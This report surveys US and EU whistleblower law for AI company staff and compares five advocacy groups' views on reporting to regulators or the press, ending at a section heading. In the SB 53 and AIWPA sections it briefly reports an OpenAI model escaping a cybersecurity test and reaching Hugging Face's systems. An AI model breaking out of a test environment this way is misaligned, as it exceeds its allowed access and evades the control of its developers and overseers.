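# Whistleblower groups' positions on protected reporting channels for AI company staff

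## What protection AI insiders have now, and who the five groups are

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation they work for or with. The AI insiders who could do this are current or former employees, contractors and outside testers with non-public knowledge of an AI company's work. Five nonprofits advise them, represent them or lobby on their behalf: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, Whistleblower Aid, Psst.org and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). These groups work mostly with American law, much of it Californian, because most leading developers have their headquarters in California.

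That law leaves a large gap because, for private-sector staff, it mostly protects reports of law-breaking, and many of the dangers that worry AI insiders don't break any law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though safety tests show that, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, it gives very effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If the company fired an employee for taking those results to the government, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect them unless the release violated an existing rule.

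### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The issue became public through a non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign. It barred them from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He refused to sign, risking equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth and that news outlets estimated at $1.7 to $2 million.

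AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that the agreements also forbade people to mention the agreements' existence, so outsiders didn't know their scope until Kokotajlo declined to sign. Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, except where the obligation was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

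OpenAI's retreat did not change the law. US courts generally let competent adults sign away their rights. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but an employee cannot know in advance whether they will.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind; six withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar risk-related criticism and to stop threatening staff's vested equity. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and a culture that tolerates open criticism so long as staff protect trade secrets.

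The signatories' last request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

### What the law protects in each channel

An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board. A governmental report goes to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, and a public one goes to the press or directly to the public. The channel partly determines whether the report is a protected disclosure, meaning one for which the employer cannot legally punish the person who made it.

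AI insiders' protection also depends on the state they work in, since no single federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, with separate laws for railways, food companies and finance. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that AI-safety warnings generally fall outside all of these laws. (Karl Koch is AIWI's founder.) The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would add a law for AI.

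The main statute protecting most AI insiders today is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe the employer has broken a federal, state or local law and reports it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not list the press as a recipient. It also does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

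Trade-secret law makes going public even riskier. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover someone who gives the same document to a journalist, or who brings a regulator evidence of a danger that is legal. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by poaching one employee, and publication could help bad actors copy dangerous capabilities.

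### SB 53 and its critics

California's legislature tried to close part of the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act mainly requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. It also extends whistleblower rights in two tiers.

The wider tier builds on section 1102.5. Because the new duties are law, any employee who reasonably believes the company has breached them can report it with protection. Examples of breaches are making a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk and failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this protection as the act's major success, because employees can now correct their company's published safety claims,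 though only to the authorities.

The narrower tier covers dangers that break no law and applies only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include anyone with some responsibility for information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide how broadly to read it.

The danger they report must also result from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.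 A cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify, even if it causes that much harm.

AIWI criticizes this threshold in the article Koch co-wrote. Sayidali and colleagues prefer "substantial and specific danger", the test in the law that protects federal employees, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe. They point to an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand. SB 53's narrower tier would have applied only if the employee had a covered role and grounds to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. AIWI is more positive about the act as a precedent, and counts it among the laws that the Right to Warn case influenced.

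Elsewhere, private-sector staff already have protection close to the federal test. Illinois protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger", although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception to the states' focus on law-breaking. New York's law covers contractors and can protect a report about a risk of significant harm to one person.

Early drafts of SB 53 would have covered contractors too. Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed them, along with board members and most employees. An expert panel convened by Newsom had recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that companies were worried about trade secrets and publicity, and that wider protection would invite unfair use.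 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details. The final text is more generous on the casualty threshold, which an early draft had set at 100 people.

Most of the act's listed "critical safety incidents" involve actual injury or damage, but a covered employee may report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk before any harm occurs. Winshell therefore goes too far in also concluding that the act gives insiders almost no protection until harm has occurred. An employee who reports early does have to estimate the size of the harm in advance, which is difficult. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects companies to fight over these qualifications in court.

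Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month and brief its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must give staff written notice of their rights each year. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation. An employee who files a sincere but poorly founded report and is then identified may therefore have no claim.

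Only developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and that earn over $500 million a year must run this channel. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one such developer from public information, OpenAI.

The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with a cap of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit is the more serious deterrent because the employee can ask for a court order and legal fees, and the act shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. Luskin notes that the act does not explicitly mention back pay or compensatory damages.

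### Where an insider can report

California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to whichever authority seems appropriate. The office has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken.

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI company staff to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) had described the portal, which is not specific to AI, seven years earlier. Users connect through Tor, software that conceals where a message comes from, and receive a code that lets them continue the correspondence without giving a name.

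On 17 November 2026 James announced an AI safety unit in her office that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, a state law requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices and promptly report serious incidents (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). She was still building the team at the time. As of early December the portal is open, but the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The act also requires a state office to create a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law for protection against retaliation.

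The European Union has a reporting channel specifically for AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened it in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. They can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

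AIWI welcomed the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), and disclosed that it had given limited input on the policies behind the channel. It highlighted the promises that three dedicated staff would receive all reports, acknowledge each within seven days, and share identifying details only with the reporter's consent. AIWI could not verify how the channel works in practice. An employee in California may use it but gains no EU protection from retaliation by doing so. For people on EU contracts, protection for reporting AI Act violations was due to start in August 2026. Until then, they had to rely on confidentiality or on other EU laws that covered the same conduct.

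### The five groups

None of the five is a large organisation, and for most of them AI is a recent addition to older work.

Whistleblower lawyers founded the National Whistleblower Center in Washington in 1988. Its main work is education and lobbying for laws that protect and reward people who report to government. It also helps whistleblowers find lawyers. AI is one of its several campaigns, and it has endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

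The Government Accountability Project, also in Washington, dates from 1977. It provides legal representation and lobbies, and by its own count has helped more than 8,000 whistleblowers, most of them in fields unrelated to AI. It too has endorsed the bill.

Whistleblower Aid is a legal nonprofit started in 2017 by John Tye, a former State Department official and whistleblower, and the lawyer Mark Zaid. It represents individuals free of charge. Its best-known client is Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021. It takes clients from across government and business, not just AI companies.

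Psst.org is newer and smaller. Amber Scorah and Jennifer Gibson launched it in 2024 to help people in technology and government, including AI insiders, who have seen something troubling but are not ready to come forward. Its main tool is the Psst Safe, an encrypted online deposit box.

AIWI is the only one of the five groups that works solely on AI. Koch founded it in Berlin as OAISIS, and it became the AI Whistleblower Initiative in 2025. It does research and policy work and runs Third Opinion, a service that puts insiders' questions to outside experts. It refers people who need a lawyer to other organisations.

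This report compares the groups using two labels that none of them uses. Regulator-first is the view that insiders should normally report to government before the press, and that protection should centre on that route. Press-inclusive is the view that journalists are a legitimate route, to be considered alongside the others and with legal advice. These views are the ends of a range, and the Right to Warn signatories stood somewhere between them. They would have gone first to a confidential process if a good one had existed, with the press as a fallback.

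## The campaign for protected reporting to government: the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project

The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) and the Government Accountability Project (GAP) both want federal law to protect AI insiders who warn the government. NWC has published far more about AI than GAP, and of the five groups it comes closest to the regulator-first view.

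Part of the argument for reporting to government is that it has powers journalists lack. A regulator or a congressional committee can demand a company's internal test results and question its executives under oath, and some regulators can fine the company. According to the National Whistleblower Center's campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, insiders' information is crucial if the government is to police such a new technology.

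Congress has repeatedly forbidden employers to punish staff for reporting to an agency, and some agencies accept anonymous reports. According to Whistleblower Network News, Stephen Kohn, NWC's co-founder and chairman, advised AI staff in 2024 that the safest course was to file a confidential, anonymous complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

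The SEC's record is good evidence that such a system can work. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the agency has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But the SEC has securities laws to enforce and staff to investigate breaches of them. No federal agency has a comparable mandate over advanced AI, so an official who is warned about a danger that breaks no law may have no power to act.

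### What NWC and Kohn advise about the press

The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) and Kohn urge caution about the press but don't tell insiders to avoid it. In its tips for journalists, NWC warns that working with the press may not always be in a whistleblower's interest, because protection depends on what people disclose, to whom and how. *Whistleblowing to the Media*, a guide from Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, covers the difficulties for people who go to the media and hope to keep their legal protection or receive an award.

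Elsewhere Kohn supports disclosures to the press and the public more strongly. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Washington Post Video Explains What It Means to be A Whistleblower* quotes him calling free speech, a free press and the right to petition Congress the three pillars of whistleblowing. On a page about talking to the press, the firm cites the Watergate reporting as evidence that disclosures to the media can serve the public interest. In reviewing its work in 2025, the National Whistleblower Center also argued that AI staff must be able to warn "regulators and the public".

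None of the media guidance is specific to AI. NWC's preference for government shows mainly in the protections it campaigns for.

### The securities-law route open today

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* explains how AI insiders can already use the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. An insider who wants to stay anonymous hires a lawyer, who files the report and handles all contact with the agency. If the information leads to sanctions of at least $1 million, the insider can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected, but must reveal their identity to the agency before claiming it.

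The SEC's whistleblower programme can also cover private companies, including those that have filed a Form D, the notice a company gives the SEC when it raises money without a public offering. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the commission.

The insider still needs a possible breach of securities law. An AI company might commit one by telling investors that a model had passed its safety tests when it had failed them. If the company described the same dangerous model honestly, the insider would have a much weaker case.

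Kohn's firm used this route against OpenAI in July 2024, on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers. In a letter to the SEC, the firm alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The firm also alleged that the agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and keep the agreements secret.

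The firm asked the SEC to make OpenAI stop using such agreements, tell current and former staff that the agreements were void, and pay fines even if it had already corrected them. It also wanted awards for people who report illegal agreements. The public learned of the complaint after a congressional source gave it to The Washington Post.

The firm has a financial interest in this advice. Its guide for AI employees invites them to arrange a consultation, and whistleblower lawyers commonly take a share of any award. The firm also has close ties to NWC. David Colapinto, a founding partner, is NWC's co-founder and general counsel (National Whistleblower Center, *National Whistleblower Day 2026 Emphasizes Bipartisan Efforts to Strengthen Legal Protections*, 2026), and proceeds from Kohn's handbook for whistleblowers support the centre. The rule against gagging SEC whistleblowers is real regardless,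 but an insider weighing the firm's view of the "safest" route should know about its financial interest.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The AIWPA would protect reports about dangers that break no law, which the securities route mostly leaves out. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting need only reasonably believe that the problem meets one of these definitions.

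Bullock and Arnold expect the danger test to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. The Government Accountability Project describes a similar limit in the federal employees' law that supplied the wording. Under that law, a difference of opinion about policy is not protected unless the employee reasonably believes the policy will lead to something like a specific danger or a breach of law. An AI researcher who only thinks the company is moving too fast would probably not qualify, but one who could point to a particular test result and the harm likely to follow would have a better claim.

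The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. An employee would not have to work on safety to report a lawful danger, as they must under California's SB 53. They could report to:

- a regulator, a law enforcement agency or the Attorney General;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

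The list does not include journalists or watchdog organisations such as NWC, and Bullock and Arnold conclude that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to them. The bill would protect people who testify in or assist with an official investigation.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. The employee would generally have several years to sue, but the initial complaint would follow the procedure in the aviation whistleblower law, which has a shorter deadline.

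Access to a jury matters because agencies can fail to enforce rights that look strong in the statute. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The AI bill borrows its danger test from the whistleblower law for federal employees, who cannot take retaliation claims to a jury. Tom Devine, GAP's legal director, said at NWC's annual event in July 2026 that he now has to warn federal employees against asserting their rights under that law.

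An employee who won a case under the AIWPA would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. NWC favors the doubling because it deters companies as punitive damages would, but without the heavy burden of proof. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration first, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not take away an employee's protection for reporting to Congress.

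The bill offers no rewards. NWC says this is because Congress usually creates them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. For now, an insider who hopes for an award must report a violation covered by a programme such as the SEC's.

### One warning, three recipients

Suppose an employee preparing a cybersecurity test finds a gap in the test environment that would let the model reach outside systems, as an OpenAI model did when it reached Hugging Face. The team leader knows about the gap but decides to run the test anyway. The employee can identify the model, the gap and the likely harm, so they could reasonably believe that the danger is substantial and specific and that the company has failed to respond to it.

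The bill would protect the employee for reporting to a supervisor with authority over them or to a senator, and they would not have to try the company before going to the senator. It would not protect them for telling a reporter. The company could fire them for doing so and try to enforce a confidentiality agreement, because the ban on waivers covers only rights that the bill creates.

An employee who went to a senator and then, a few days later, to a reporter would have to show that the report to the senator contributed to their dismissal. The company would reply that it would have fired anyone who gave its test results to a newspaper.

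Small changes in the facts could also defeat the claim. If nobody at the company knew about the gap until the employee mentioned it, the company had not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might leave that first warning to a supervisor unprotected. The employee could argue that the gap was also a security vulnerability, but that definition concerns someone acquiring the AI system, and the employee's concern is that the AI system will break into someone else's system.

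### The changes AIWI and CARMA propose

AIWI supports the bill and wants Congress to strengthen it. In July 2026 it published amendments proposed by Gitau and colleagues, together with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that reporting the danger alone would be enough for protection. They argue that federal whistleblower law has no precedent for the phrase, that courts would need years to settle its meaning, and that employers could meanwhile cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

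They also argue that the phrase would make an employee prove both the danger and the poor response to it. That somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But a company could dispute whether the belief was reasonable, and the employee may not know what managers have done about the problem. Deleting the phrase would also protect the first warning in the example above.

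Another amendment would protect reports of breaches of state AI laws. The bill would not currently protect a researcher who reported that a company had broken SB 53, unless the same conduct also breached federal law or met the danger test. California law may protect that researcher, but Gitau and colleagues think it perverse for a federal AI statute to cover less than some state laws do. They would also let state regulators and attorneys general receive protected reports. The current text refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying a federal one, so this change would remove some doubt about whether state agencies count.

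The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. An AI company may give an independent organisation access to an unreleased model without employing or paying the people who test it. If these testers discovered that the company had published only the favourable results, the bill might not protect them against that company. AIWI and CARMA would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress similarly extended the Sarbanes-Oxley protections to employees of public companies' subsidiaries after courts had read those protections narrowly.

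On remedies, Gitau and colleagues first propose that the bill explicitly include equity, because the bill does not mention it and courts have disagreed about whether unvested equity counts. Self-reported figures put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Double back pay for one year would be about $1.1 million if a court counted equity, but roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it did not.

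For staff on work visas, losing a job can mean having to leave the country. Under the amendments, an employer that withdrew visa sponsorship because of a report would be retaliating. A worker who made a credible case could receive permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.

Gitau and colleagues also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer could show otherwise. California already has such a rule. The bill's existing test is fairly favourable to employees, who need only show that the report was a contributing factor, but even that can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused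 her of sex discrimination, which she denies. If her objections qualified as protected reports, the proposed rule would have required OpenAI to show that it had not fired her in retaliation.

Several further amendments would let officials or courts act against employers more directly:

- A court could keep an employee in their job while the case continued.
- Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to discourage protected reports, even if they never tried to enforce them.
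- The Labor Department could fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue per violation.
- Individual managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison.

The fines and prison terms might reduce support for the bill. In 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry, and they considered the bill minimally burdensome because companies could comply simply by not retaliating. Protecting evaluators and removing the "failure to respond" wording would affect which warnings the law covers more than the penalties would, and would place less burden on companies that behave well. The amendments would also give limited protection to people who go public.

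### From the 2025 endorsements to the defence bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AIWPA on 15 May 2025. Its Senate sponsors, including Grassley, were three Republicans and three Democrats, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the House version. NWC issued a statement the same day. Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists both NWC and GAP among the bill's first endorsers and quotes Kohn calling the bill "a turning point" for transparency and accountability at AI companies.

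In June 2025, 22 groups sent a letter supporting the bill to the chairman of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over it. Senator Chuck Grassley published the list of signatories. NWC, GAP and Psst.org signed, but Whistleblower Aid and AIWI did not. AIWI has since endorsed the bill in its own publications. Whistleblower Aid's absence from one letter is not evidence that it opposes the bill.

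By January 2026 the bill had stalled in committee, as NWC acknowledged. In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They said the amendment added protection for contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors.

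The AIWPA had not become law as of early December 2026. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, an explainer for supporters of the National Whistleblower Center (NWC), Smulison describes the bill as a central priority for the group and both versions as still pending. In October 2026 the NWC was still asking supporters to press their representatives to pass it. A new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). If neither the bill nor the defence amendment passes before then, the sponsors will have to start again.

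The FTC Whistleblower Act, introduced on 9 October 2026, would open another government route by protecting current and former employees who report breaches of consumer-protection or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) says the bill would also create incentives to come forward. An AI insider might use it to report that a company had deceived consumers about a product's safety, but it would not cover reports of dangers that broke no law. It is unclear whether NWC or GAP has endorsed the bill.

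### GAP's position and its legal help

GAP has published little of its own on AI, and its clearest statements come from Dana Gold, its director of advocacy and strategy. In 2024 she described staff at privately held companies such as OpenAI as "very vulnerable legally". Her remarks appear in *Government Accountability Project*, a profile in AIWI's directory of support organisations. Gold pointed to a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report certain cyber incidents but does not protect employees who reveal that their company failed to report them.

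Gold thought new legislation unlikely at the time. She suggested that the technology industry adopt professional ethics standards like those of engineers, lawyers and doctors, and that companies treat employees as an early-warning system. GAP endorsed the AIWPA the following year. The two approaches are compatible, since a professional code could give an engineer grounds to object to a launch and the bill could protect the engineer who reported the danger. A voluntary code alone would not give a dismissed engineer the right to sue, as the bill would.

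GAP also represents whistleblowers, for free or at greatly reduced rates. It prefers people to contact it as early as possible and can stay with them throughout a case. Its own staff handle legal work and help with evidence, while partners provide media support, digital security and psychological care. According to AIWI's profile, GAP works with journalists to expose wrongdoing, so its support for protected reporting to government doesn't exclude the press. In its guide for journalists, GAP warns that a source's protection depends on their employer, the information and how they disclose it.

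GAP may still be unable to take an AI insider's case. It has no strong background in AI, and it accepts only cases with a legal dimension, though possible law-breaking is enough. This legal requirement could exclude warnings about some of the lawful dangers that prompted the Right to Warn letter. If the AIWPA passed, retaliation over such a warning would become a legal matter that GAP could presumably take on.

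The profile lists GAP's lawyers as licensed in Maryland, Florida and the District of Columbia, so an insider with a claim under California law might need another lawyer as well. GAP also has no anonymous intake, so it is a poor first contact for someone not yet ready to give their name.

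## Confidential advice before an insider reports: Whistleblower Aid, Psst.org and Third Opinion

An AI insider who has noticed something troubling may not know whether it is dangerous, whether it is illegal or whom they can safely tell. Whistleblower Aid, Psst.org and AIWI's Third Opinion service all offer help at that stage. All three hold that an insider should get confidential advice early, and that the reporting route should depend on the facts of the case and the insider's aims. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst.org's lawyers may suggest a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator, depending on what the insider wants to achieve.

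AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* advises people to see a lawyer before taking any action, since even an internal complaint can expose them to retaliation. Attorney–client privilege covers what they tell the lawyer in order to get legal advice, so the lawyer normally cannot disclose it without their consent. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a company that sues an employee can still ask which documents they copied.

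### Whistleblower Aid

Whistleblower Aid prefers insiders to make first contact through SecureDrop, a system for anonymous messages that runs over Tor. They use a personal computer on a network unconnected with their employer, and describe the wrongdoing, how they learned of it and whom they have already told. Whistleblower Aid promises that even this first message is privileged. The message can be anonymous, but the lawyers give legal advice only after verifying the sender's identity. If the group turns someone down, it usually tells them within two weeks.

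Whistleblower Aid charges clients nothing except a small share of any SEC award. According to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*, about half of the group's cases involve technology, and its own staff handle digital security, evidence, media work and counselling as well as law. It does not offer clients financial support. Its lawyers are licensed in New York, Connecticut, Maryland and the District of Columbia, so a claim under California law would probably need another lawyer from its network.

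Whistleblower Aid combines reports to government with disclosures to the press, as it did for Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021. John Tye, the group's founder, said in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that he first advised her to file with the SEC. She hesitated because she didn't want to be adversarial toward the company. Tye argued that filing would trigger federal protection against retaliation and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. Her lawyers filed eight complaints alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

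The press campaign ran alongside the filings, starting with Wall Street Journal stories in September 2021 based on Haugen's documents. She gave her name on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate committee two days later, and almost 20 news outlets published coordinated stories from late October, as AIWI's *Frances Haugen* recounts. Whistleblower Aid redacted the documents, managed the media rollout and helped organise the hearing, according to The Information. By then it had spent well over $250,000 on the case. Haugen had first wanted to stay anonymous. Tye thought that was reasonable, but told her she could not stay anonymous and also have a public voice on policy.

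The SEC filings did not protect everything she did. Federal law let her give documents to the SEC and Congress, as her confidentiality agreement with Facebook acknowledged, but neither gave her a right to pass them to the Journal. Tye was also relying on courts to extend the anti-retaliation rules to someone who had already left the company. A Facebook spokesperson called the documents "stolen", but Facebook never sued. Some observers thought a lawsuit would only have deepened the backlash against Facebook, so publicity may have protected her from being sued.

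Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, went to the government before the press. He told CNN that he had exhausted every internal option, Lyngaas reports in *Meet the former Twitter exec blowing the whistle on the company*. Twitter fired him in January 2022, by its account for poor performance. In July he sent a disclosure of about 200 pages to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and lawmakers. A Democratic congressional aide then gave it to CNN, which published its story with The Washington Post on 23 August, according to CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022). Zatko also gave interviews to CNN.

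The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements similarly reached The Washington Post through a congressional source. A report to Congress can therefore become public without the insider giving a journalist anything, which makes it harder for the employer to accuse them of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Whistleblower Aid still works this way. It announced in *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025) that six clients had filed a disclosure with Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. They alleged that Meta had deleted or doctored research on harm to children in virtual reality and other products. Two were due to testify in the Senate the next day.

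The group accepts cases with no clear law-breaking if the public interest is significant, but its entry in AIWI's directory excludes cases in which nobody suspects law-breaking. In its own intake instructions, the group asks for a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality", and "abuse" could cover some conduct that nobody suspects is illegal.

For AI insiders, as with complaints to the SEC, this limit may depend on whether the company has been honest about the danger. An employee whose company released a dangerous model and was open about the danger might have no violation to allege. Haugen's lawyers could allege that Facebook had misled investors about amplifying angry posts, so they did not need a law against the amplification itself.

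Whistleblower Aid appears to have published almost nothing about AI on its own site. Its clearest statement, in AIWI's directory, is that AI is "a critical technology that deserves the public's eye". According to the same entry, the group is willing to consult Third Opinion's experts in AI cases.

An older version of Whistleblower Aid's website distinguished whistleblowing from leaking, which it defined as giving classified or confidential information to someone not legally authorised to receive it. The group promised never to help anyone leak classified material but made no such promise about corporate secrets. By its definition, some of what Haugen gave the Journal might count as a leak. In practice, the group supports disclosure to the press, but it first secures whatever legal protection a government filing can provide.

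### Psst.org and the Safe

Psst.org is for people who may hold only one piece of the evidence. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer, says in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that technology companies responded to Haugen by restricting access to information and watching staff more closely. Fewer employees now see all the evidence. Several may share a worry without knowing it because nobody wants to speak first, which Gibson calls the "first mover problem".

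The Psst Safe, which opened in January 2025, uses information escrow, holding a report back until a set condition is met. As TIME described it at launch, an insider opens the Safe in a browser, selects their industry, employer and subject from menus, and describes the concern. They can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, anonymously if they prefer, or tell Psst.org to do nothing unless someone else reports something similar. Psst.org's lawyers look for matches and put two people in touch only if both agree. The pair can then decide whether to take the matter further, for example to a journalist, a regulator or a court.

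Advice is free, and lawyers in the network may take a share of any money a worker wins in a lawsuit. AIWI's *Psst.org* says that first consultations are privileged even when the insider stays anonymous, whereas Whistleblower Aid needs a name before it can advise. It tells people not to attach documents to their first message and not to use a work device, email account or network.

Psst.org also welcomes technology workers who are unsure whether their concern is serious. Its examples include a policy that seems illegal and "a product that could cause harm". That makes it a more natural first contact than Whistleblower Aid for someone worried about a danger that breaks no law.

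In its first year, Psst.org received about 100 requests for help, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe. Gibson told GIJN that matching had connected at least one employee's concerns with a colleague's, but that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. This suggests that the Safe has so far worked mainly as a way to reach a lawyer. There is little evidence yet on whether matching encourages people to come forward who would otherwise have stayed silent.

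In Psst.org's first case, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting the technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. Karen Hao reported the story in The Atlantic. Gibson said that acting as a group made it harder for Microsoft to tell who had provided the information. The case supports her argument for collective disclosure, but it predates the Safe, so it doesn't show how well matching strangers works. It also shows that Psst.org will help insiders reach the press about conduct that may be legal.

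Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, came to Psst.org as an individual. He has sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, alleging that it ignored major security flaws in the messaging service. Psst.org advised him on disclosure and helped him find an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him.

### What escrow can and cannot protect

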